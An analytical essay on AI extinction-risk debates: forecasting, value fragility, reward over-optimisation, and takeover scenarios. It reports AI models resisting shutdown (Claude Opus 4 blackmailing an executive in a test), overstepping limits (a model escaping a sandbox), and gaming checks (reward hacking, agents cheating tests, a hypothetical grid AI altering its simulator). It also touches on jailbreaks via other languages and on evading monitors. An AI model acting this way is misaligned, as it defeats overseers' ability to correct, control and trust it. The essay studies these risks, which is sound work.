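In 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that both men were sincere but objects that such warnings can distract from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that already need legislation. He adds that they may even serve as advertising, since they imply that the product is very powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he goes further, arguing that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and that the real dispute is about framing rather than probabilities. The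 writer Natasha Lennard made a similar case that autumn.

The charge of distraction is right only if attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine four ways this might happen: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians steering legislation the same way. They find little evidence that warnings of extinction caused any of these. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. These examples predate the alarm Ball was writing about, and experiments on what people worry about are a more direct test.

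Even proof that talk of extinction distracts from other problems would only be a reason to talk about it differently, and wouldn't change the probability of extinction. People's motives don't settle that probability either. Nielsen calls explanations based on self-interest "too glib", because many people who warn about AI have given up the chance of a fortune, and sceptics have an even stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich.

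Ball has a better point about responsibility. In 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to be in a sealed test environment found a way to reach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports described it as having "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball writes that its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention".

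Swoboda and colleagues call a general form of this idea the Argument from Human Frailty. In this argument, if AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, recklessness or malice, people should work on those and needn't spend much on the risks of superintelligence. They reply that this advice is empty if every possible disaster counts as a result of human frailty, and that if only some do, people have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter.

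Mitchell's diagnosis is only partly reassuring. Ordinary security would have prevented the incident, but one of the world's leading AI companies failed to apply it, and the failure happened in testing, before any customer had adopted the model. People who fear a catastrophe at an AI company have no reason to worry less because the cause might be carelessness.

### Numbers without a track record

Ball also says that Hubinger's 10 per cent seems "plucked out of thin air". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the same objection systematically. Insurers can base a probability on past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids partly by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. Without either basis,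 estimates of the risk from AI rest on personal judgement.

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated risks such as human extinction from AI and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 0.25 per cent or below, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or above. Few people in either group changed their minds, despite a financial incentive to persuade others.

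Track records can't easily settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it accurately, but the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If they forecast different events, each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, before the better forecaster reliably scored better. If they forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone makes in a lifetime.

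Data on present harms are little help in estimating the risk from future AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's technology, not the kind people fear. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. It recommends inventing detailed disaster scenarios and then analysing them.

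All this is a strong argument against treating 10 per cent as a measurement, and it applies equally to 0.38 per cent or zero. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high. For example, people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or start making forecasts about it, and one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. But correcting an unreliable number by an unknown amount doesn't make it reliable, so a government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a guess.

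Part of their answer is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the restriction has to justify it. They would start with policies that help whether or not the danger is real. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who has been right about AI progress, and that people can use them alongside scenarios and other qualitative predictions. Both positions are reasonable, but neither is evidence about how likely extinction is.

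Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports more research, but astronomers could study the asteroid from a distance, whereas some of the decisive observations of an AI system may not be possible until someone has built it.

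### What fast progress has changed

Many sceptics have also based their case on AI improving slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark of hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September.

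The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different impression. It grades the "loudest" public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by August were wrong, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five forecasts chosen for loudness are a tiny and unusual sample. The two results are also compatible, since bold executives can predict dates that are too early while almost everyone else predicts dates that are too late.

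AI progress has most weakened the arguments that rest on what AI can't do. Reason based part of its case on the claim that language models "have no ability to act in the world". Companies now run them as agents that write and execute code, and the OpenAI agent found its own way out of a test. Progress has also weakened LeCun's argument, though less directly, because the earlier AI arrives, the less time there is for refinement.

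The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk is somewhat less credible because they expected AI's progress in mathematics to come a few years later than it did. An error of a few years makes little difference to a forecast for 2100, but it matters more if their estimate was low because they doubted that very powerful AI would arrive this century.

New breakthroughs do less to undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their guide says a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because they expect the delay to come from slow adoption, not slow technical progress. There is some evidence against them on adoption too. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Revenue that high usually means customers use the tools heavily, but it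 doesn't show how much control they have handed over to AI, which is what matters for safety. *AI is not normal technology* also questions the evidence in their favour, arguing that effects that are gradual at first needn't stay gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because human teams are already close to the limit set by chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The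 prediction has held so far, since a tie isn't a meaningful win for AI. It would be proved wrong if the bots pulled well ahead over the next few seasons instead of leveling off near their current performance. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but that is harder to test because few experiments require participants to give up much.

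The other objections don't depend on how fast AI improves. Even if it improved twice as fast, the usefulness of power wouldn't show that AI will seize it, there would still be no record of past extinctions, and Ball's complaint about who controls the debate would still stand.

The development most likely to overturn the sceptical case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it, though they expect outside obstacles to limit what such a system could do. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

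Some well-informed people still expect full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040, and about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even this forecast, which now counts as slow, leaves 14 years for the kind of refinement that took about 50 years in aviation.

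## Whether a small error in an AI's goals can cause a total loss

Even decades of refinement might not be enough if an AI's goals have to be almost exactly right. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that they do, writing that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in reliable detail.

Yudkowsky makes the case by removing one human value at a time. An AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. An AI that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but not whether they were about anything real, would produce those feelings without any actual discovery or loved one. An AI that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that is possible.

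Yudkowsky argues that this would be pointless only by human standards, so even a very intelligent AI would not necessarily see it as pointless. Any agent has to try new things to find out what works, but he expects most would stop once more searching stopped helping, and then repeat the best option they had found. He thinks the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution, and that an AI without it has no reason to acquire it.

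Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the essay's reputation suggests. He writes that losing a single component of what people care about would destroy all value in some cases, but not in every case. His examples also aren't small errors in the ordinary sense, since each removes a whole component. An AI that liked novelty 5 per cent less than people do would presumably create a future that was slightly repetitive but not worthless. The essay doesn't explain how to tell the fatal errors from the harmless ones, but the mathematics can help.

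### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising all of them. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps changing the world to score as high as it can on its own goal.

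The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so the process wouldn't have settled.

A small error in an AI's goals need not do much harm. Suppose an AI has 10 units of some resource to divide between *a* and *b*, and the true value of the result is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best split is 5 and 5, worth 3.22. An AI that weights *a* at 60 per cent and *b* at 40 per cent will choose 6 and 4, worth 3.18. Dividing 9.8 units evenly would give the same value, so the mistake wastes about 2 per cent of the resource. But an AI whose goal omits *b* will put all 10 units into *a*, and the value falls to minus infinity. This would be a reasonable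 model if *b* were food or air.

If the true value is √a + √b instead, the best split is still 5 and 5, which is worth 4.47. An AI that omits b puts all 10 into a and gets √10, or 3.16, which is 71 per cent of the best. This might describe two kinds of entertainment, where people who lose one still have the other. The AI makes the same error in both cases, but whether people lose everything or less than a third depends on how a and b combine to produce value.

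Giving something far too little weight is much better than leaving it out. In the logarithmic case, an AI that gives b only 1 per cent of the weight leaves it 0.1 units, for a total value of about −0.01. This is far worse than 3.22 but still finite, and each further tenfold cut in the weight subtracts only about 2.3 more.

A goal that omits nothing and has nearly perfect weights can also ruin the outcome if its designers overlook diminishing returns, the fact that each extra unit of something matters less than the last. This is perhaps the clearest case of a small-looking error causing a total loss. Suppose an AI maximises 0.51a + 0.49b. A unit of a always scores slightly more than a unit of b, however much a there already is, so the AI again puts all 10 units into a.

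Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal must eventually push true value below any chosen level. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns in every attribute guarantee this. The other condition is that an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The square-root example also has diminishing returns, but the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold there because b can't go below zero, and people can live with none of it.

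Good early results don't rule out a bad outcome. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being, but include only the first two in its goal. Total value rises, levels off, and then falls, leaving the users and designers worse off than when they started. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

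The paper also describes two ways to avoid this loss. In the first, the robot leaves everything outside its goal unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain, though it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the second, the person keeps updating the goal to include whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome in the model. This is encouraging for ordinary AI systems, but people doubt that an AI that could take over would let them change its goal.

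### Rewards learned from people

To train a chatbot, developers usually show people pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Then they train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers don't give the chatbot a list of attributes or deliberately leave anything out, but the reward model makes mistakes, and the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

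*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result of the standard experiment on this question, by Gao and colleagues. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure "true" quality cheaply, and trained a model to score well on an imperfect substitute for that reward model. As the trained model moved away from its original behaviour, true quality first rose and then declined, which researchers call over-optimisation.

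A reward model with very low training error can still cause a total loss. Suppose it judges almost every answer correctly but wildly overrates one in a million. Its average error on ordinary answers is tiny, but a chatbot trained hard enough on its scores may learn to give the overrated answer every time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the gap between the learned reward and the true one can grow without limit, even if the reward model has minimised its training loss perfectly.

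Developers try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the chatbot for straying from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each answer the trained chatbot gives. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if very large errors are not rare enough.

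Suppose that one in a million of the original model's answers is overrated by the reward model by 1,000 points. If training raises that to one in a hundred, the average score goes up by 10 points and the divergence is about 0.08. Now suppose that one in a trillion answers is overrated by a million points. If training raises that to one in 100,000, the average score also goes up by 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The chatbot can therefore get the same increase in score for a far smaller penalty by exploiting a rarer and larger error. Its other answers hardly change, so it is no more useful than before.

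Kwa and colleagues prove that this works whenever the rewards have a heavy tail, which roughly means that extreme values are only moderately rarer than large ones. A model can then get an arbitrarily high score for an arbitrarily small penalty, with no gain in true quality. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The term "catastrophic" is strong, because the resulting model is no better than the original, rather than disastrously worse.

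With a light tail, very large errors are too rare for the trick to work. If the chance of an error shrank by a factor of about 2.7 with every extra point, gaining those 10 points would mean a divergence of about 10 whether the error was 1,000 points or a million. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the light-tailed case, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided that true quality has no upper bound and the errors are independent of it. Without independence, the result can fail. For example, a grader might judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but be erratic about mediocre ones. The grader would have no bias on average, yet the highest scores would go to mediocre answers that the grader happened to overrate.

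Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study how the relationship between true quality and the error in a score affects the result of optimising that score. If quality and error are independent, both follow the bell curve, and quality has four times the variance of the error, about 80 per cent of each extra point at the top of the scale reflects real quality. The score gradually stops distinguishing among the best options, but choosing by it still improves results. In their other example, large errors tend to come with low quality, and optimising the score drives quality down to its minimum. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which options the large errors affect, as well as how often they occur.

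Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would score unusually highly. The best string was so unlikely that using it 1 per cent of the time would have meant a divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. They suspect that dependence between error and quality causes over-optimisation, since it happens despite the light tails.

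Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced the usual KL divergence penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises a model much more heavily for making a rare answer common. They trained a small language model on rewards whose extremes they had exaggerated, and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. Quality rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with the Rényi penalty. They saw a similar difference when a model attacked a reward model with strings of text that can be nonsense and still earn high scores. This is good evidence that a better penalty can limit the damage from some errors that nobody has found, at least in small models.

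Two rewards with equally large errors can also have very different results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two rewards whose largest error is 0.9. The true score starts at 0.31. When the error is on bad answers that the model rarely gives, selecting increasingly hard for the flawed reward raises the true score to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. When the error is on an answer the model already gives often, the true score falls from the start. Stopping early enough therefore improves the model in the first case but only reduces the damage in the second.

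Developers can also improve the reward itself. More accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Retraining them on fresh human judgements slows over-optimisation, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

The damage in these experiments is modest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Its score on that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while its score for correct answers stayed near zero. A lawyer who relied on the model could lose a case, but that is a far smaller harm than the loss of everything people value.

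### From bad answers to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that whether a wrong goal leads to catastrophe depends on the AI's competence. A robot with random, untrained controls will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world into something people couldn't live in. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

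It gives the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to have few outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the AI raises the limits. The software would then fail the tests, so the AI changes the simulator. The outage count stays low until there is a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

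The main theorem is that a safe goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all the outcomes the AI might aim for, and p is the highest chance, averaged over the situations the AI might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D is divided by p because the AI needs backup plans. If any given outcome is possible only one time in a million, the goal has to identify something like a million safe outcomes so that one of them will be available.

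This minimum can be enormous or small. Marklund and colleagues suggest it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome for a coding agent, and the agent might need millions or billions of them. But suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and the paper's benchmark for pursuing an unrelated goal is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any AI company could supply. So the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

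It also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of backup plans could still be huge, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Human values have much more structure than either version assumes. For example, someone who knows that people hate being poisoned can work out a great deal about outcomes nobody has described.

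The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information in it can do some good if the AI's capabilities are limited enough. The catastrophe theorem is about a fully capable agent that maximises a fixed goal, whereas companies usually train a model for a limited time and then stop changing it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave as if it were maximising something.

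### Whether a safe AI needs exactly the right values

Joe Carlsmith took up that question in an essay on AI motivations, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that the distant future would be roughly worthless if an AI optimised it extremely hard for slightly wrong values, but he denies that developers need to build such an AI.

His first reason for hope is that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains them to be helpful. They pick up concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on, so later training can attach their motivations to those concepts. Evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison, couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently.

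This is a strong reply to the example of the programmer who forgets to put boredom on the list, and it weakens the assumption that an AI must learn about each outcome separately. The usual counter-reply, also made to Christiano's argument about corrigibility, is that an AI can understand what people value without valuing it too ("the genie knows but doesn't care"). Carlsmith agrees, and claims only that training is more likely to produce the motivation if the AI has the concept.

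Training rewards what graders can see. If an honest answer and a flattering one earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't make the model more honest, and if graders prefer flattery, it makes the model more flattering. A better understanding of people then makes the model better at flattery. In Vaid's experiments, the agents that cheated on a faulty test had been plainly told not to, so misunderstanding the rule probably doesn't fully explain the cheating. Narrow flaws in training have also sometimes changed a model's behaviour broadly.

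Carlsmith thinks people who cite such failures should also count the successes. He argues that good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that alignment is easier, just as strange behaviour is evidence that it is hard, and that there has been a lot of good behaviour. The argument is fair, but good behaviour is weaker evidence about an AI that could gain from misbehaving, for the reason Yudkowsky gave with his patient thief.

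Carlsmith's more important argument is for building AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. The AI would treat this refusal as a rule about its own actions, much as an honest person wouldn't tell one lie now to prevent five later. An AI with perfect long-term values might be less safe. Carlsmith expects that it too would take over if that were easy, because taking over would be the surest way to create the future it rightly valued.

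Carlsmith thinks rules of this kind can tolerate more error. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some odd cases. It would still behave honestly wherever the two agree, which might well include every case that matters. Two honest people can likewise disagree about some strange hypothetical lie and still be trustworthy in daily life. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising a photograph of a cat and creating the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough to recognise most photographs, but the most catlike image according to that idea may look nothing like a cat.

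He points out that people have at least sketched an argument that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but that nobody has made a comparable case that slightly wrong rules lead to a takeover. That does seem to be a gap, but it may be possible to fill, because companies will also want AI that works hard towards long-term results, such as making money over ten years. An AI like that has a reason to look for harmful actions that its rules technically allow. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. When a rule blocks one harmful plan, the AI finds a similar one that the rule doesn't cover.

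A small chance of failure adds up over many plans, as it does over many years. If a rule fails to block one harmful plan in a thousand, and its failures are independent, it will very probably stop an AI that considers ten such plans but almost certainly won't stop one that considers 10,000. A rule can therefore be as fragile as a goal if the AI has enough reason to get around it and enough ways to try.

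Carlsmith considers this a real difficulty and doesn't think an absolute ban would solve it. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when it has enough to gain, while one that gives it too much weight may become too cautious to be useful. Part of his answer is to limit the AI's access to the world, which leaves it fewer harmful plans to consider. The AI may also be deterred by the risk of getting caught. This approach is most plausible for AI of intermediate ability, which he hopes to use for research on making later systems safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with strange motivations to follow the rules.

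Yudkowsky has also moved away from the original argument. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he writes that the 2025 book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value, because current technology is too crude to produce "that kind of close miss". He now expects an AI whose goals seem partly right in training but whose ideal world is very different from what its makers hoped for, rather than one that cares about love, happiness and honour but not music and freedom. Showing that small errors are harmless therefore wouldn't answer him, because he thinks the errors will be large.

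## Whether mistakes could still be corrected once AI is able to take over

An error in an AI's goals, whether large or small, does permanent damage only if nobody corrects it in time. Whether people can correct it depends partly on what the AI can do when they discover the error, and partly on how many other AIs have gone wrong. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) sorts the possibilities into four kinds, and people would be much more likely to recover from some than from others.

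All four involve a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one AI or a set of AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. The first critical try comes when any AI or set of AIs first has this advantage.

People may not know when AI has become able to take over, and there may be no definite point at which it does. The chance that an attempted takeover would succeed might be 5 per cent for one AI, 20 per cent for its successor and 60 per cent for the next.

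People could also get through a critical try without solving anything. Suppose developers can't tell whether a new AI is only pretending to be well behaved. If ordinary training happens never to produce this pretence, they are safe from it no matter how little they understand. Developers' ignorance therefore doesn't guarantee disaster, though relying on such luck would be a terrible gamble.

### One AI acting alone, or many at once

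The simplest case is a single AI that could take over without any other AI's help. Carlsmith roughly counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a common origin and are working toward the same result in the world, so a million copies in data centres on three continents could count as a single AI. If that agent tries to take over, the result is a disaster that nobody could correct afterwards.

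Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no AI is ever able to take over. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one AI, by spreading power widely and constantly improving their defences. This becomes much harder if an AI can copy or improve itself so quickly that it is far ahead before anyone responds.

Those defences would probably include other AIs. A bank might need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and an army might need AI weapons against an enemy that has them. That creates the second kind of advantage, in which several AIs are able to work together and could take over if they did. People can make this less likely by relying more on tools that don't pursue goals of their own and on defences whose workings humans can verify. They can also deny AIs the private channels they would need for planning.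 Carlsmith still expects some set of AIs to reach this position eventually if development continues unabated.

A plot needs more than one failure, because every AI whose help is essential has to join. Any of these AIs could stop the plot by refusing, and any AI that knew about it could alert people while they still had time to act.

The third kind doesn't require the AIs to plot together. They needn't know about each other and might even be enemies. Suppose an AI escapes from its developer in one country and starts copying itself onto other computers, and a few days later an unrelated AI does the same somewhere else. People could contain either one, but not a whole series of them at once. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid than a plot, because cutting off communication between the AIs doesn't prevent it.

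Many AIs would be unlikely to turn on people in the same week without a common trigger. A war or natural disaster could provide one by giving them all a better chance of seizing power at the same moment. One AI's attempt could also set off others, which might see an opportunity in the confusion or fear that the crackdown would ruin their own chances later.

In the fourth kind, the AIs make separate attempts to seize power, spread over a long period. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then. This kind gives people the most opportunity to correct mistakes, and it leads to disaster only if they repeatedly fail to do so.

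Whether people have enough time to correct a mistake depends on how fast they respond. Suppose unrelated escapes happen at random, about twice a year, and people can handle only one at a time. If they need 30 days to recover from an escape, there is about a 15 per cent chance that another will begin before they finish. If they need three days, the chance is under 2 per cent. If a war set off five escapes in a week, people would be overwhelmed at either speed.

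One commenter on Carlsmith's post thought this left out a likelier danger, that people could lose control without any AI having a decisive advantage. People might start a process they could stop but won't. For example, a government could find that the AI running its pension system was making bad decisions but keep it because nobody else knew how to pay the pensions.

Another commenter objected to the whole approach because they thought only careful study of existing systems could show what AI agents will do. They argued that someone told fifty years ago that everyone in 2024 would rely on an AI in their phone might have expected it to take over, yet nobody worries that Siri will conspire to give us all wrong directions to the shops. Someone replied that Siri isn't capable of threatening coordination, and that by the time AIs are, people may well know enough about how they work not to worry.

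### How much practice is enough

That hope depends on what people can learn from weaker systems. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he expects them to learn a great deal before then from experiments and trial and error, as in ordinary research and development. For instance, they can already study small-scale models of alignment failures.

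Yudkowsky agrees that people learn from repeated attempts. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines that every time an AI destroys everything, people get to go back four years and try again. He thinks they would work out which ideas succeed within a hundred years, or about 25 attempts. He worries that in the real world they get only one.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argues that even fairly fast AI progress would allow more than one attempt, as long as it is continuous. Like Kraus, she thinks the case for a single attempt depends on a sharp break between existing AI and superintelligence, and she complains that the book hardly defends this assumption.

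In a later exchange on Less Wrong, Collier agreed that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but argued that gradual progress gives people a real chance of avoiding this. She argued that taking over the world is hard and that being clever may not be enough. To engineer new organisms, for example, an AI might have to run many slow experiments in a real laboratory. She therefore expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but can't defeat everyone by themselves, and what happens in that range would depend heavily on how people respond.

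According to a reply to her review, which she quoted, a failed takeover by a weaker AI might provide useful information but would not give people real experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. That is true almost by definition, but how much it matters depends on how different the two AIs are, because lessons from the weaker one help only if they apply to the stronger one.

One of the book's defenders gave reasons to expect that it won't. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. In the book's story, Sable's new way of thinking similarly gets past its developers' alarms. An alarm trained to detect thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts may miss the same thoughts when they are framed in terms of electricity and air pressure. Another commenter suggested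 that an AI that developed a sense of humour might get past a humourless overseer, who would take its sarcasm literally.

Collier answered that many supervision methods have worked perfectly well. She also objected that the book assumes the outcome by calling the safeguards "shallow" and the AI's abilities "deep". She is right that the story can't establish that every safeguard will fail. But the examples show that a safeguard can work in the conditions its makers expected and fail in slightly different ones. She also accepted that the margin for error will shrink as AI improves.

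Progress could also be gradual for a long time and then jump. *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises this possibility for AI that can do research by itself. Developers might find it hard to stop at a system that can do such research but isn't yet much more competent than people. Those who hope to use AI of roughly human ability to prepare for superintelligence need that stage to last.

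Both sides accept that developers can learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about how much. Suppose a superintelligence would have 20 separate faults, any one of them fatal, and work on weaker AIs gives developers a 95 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. Their chance of fixing all 20 is only about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per fault, it rises to about 82 per cent. With only three faults, 95 per cent per fault would give them about an 86 per cent chance of fixing them all. Nobody knows how many fatal faults there would be, or how many of them would show up in weaker AIs.

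Evidence about this may also come too late. In a 2016 exchange about learning systems, Yudkowsky's correspondent hoped they could at least agree that which problems would be hard was an empirical question. Yudkowsky was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage", because if simple systems misbehaved, the other side might expect greater predictive power to fix them. Even if that was right, Yudkowsky wrote, "I'm not sure the world doesn't end before then."

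Correction therefore depends on whether people can fix a worsening fault before it becomes irreversible. Suppose that takes twelve weeks. If people need five weeks to notice the fault, four to find the cause and agree on a remedy, and two to carry it out, they finish with a week to spare. If AI develops twice as fast and the fault becomes irreversible in six weeks, they finish five weeks too late, even though they are just as competent.

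The speeds in this example are plausible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. AI might also speed up the search for faults, but only if companies use it for that and can trust the results.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

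Developers find many faults by testing, so they are more likely to correct an AI's faults before it can take over if it behaves in tests as it does in use. Encouragingly, Collier points out that developers' methods now deal reasonably well with behaviour like that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

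Open hostility is easy to see, however, and a model has little to gain from delaying it. Tests are less reliable when a model can recognise them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

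In 2025, Anthropic studied whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it judged that it was being tested. It gave the model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, the model first had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the cases it described as real and 6.5 per cent of those it described as tests.

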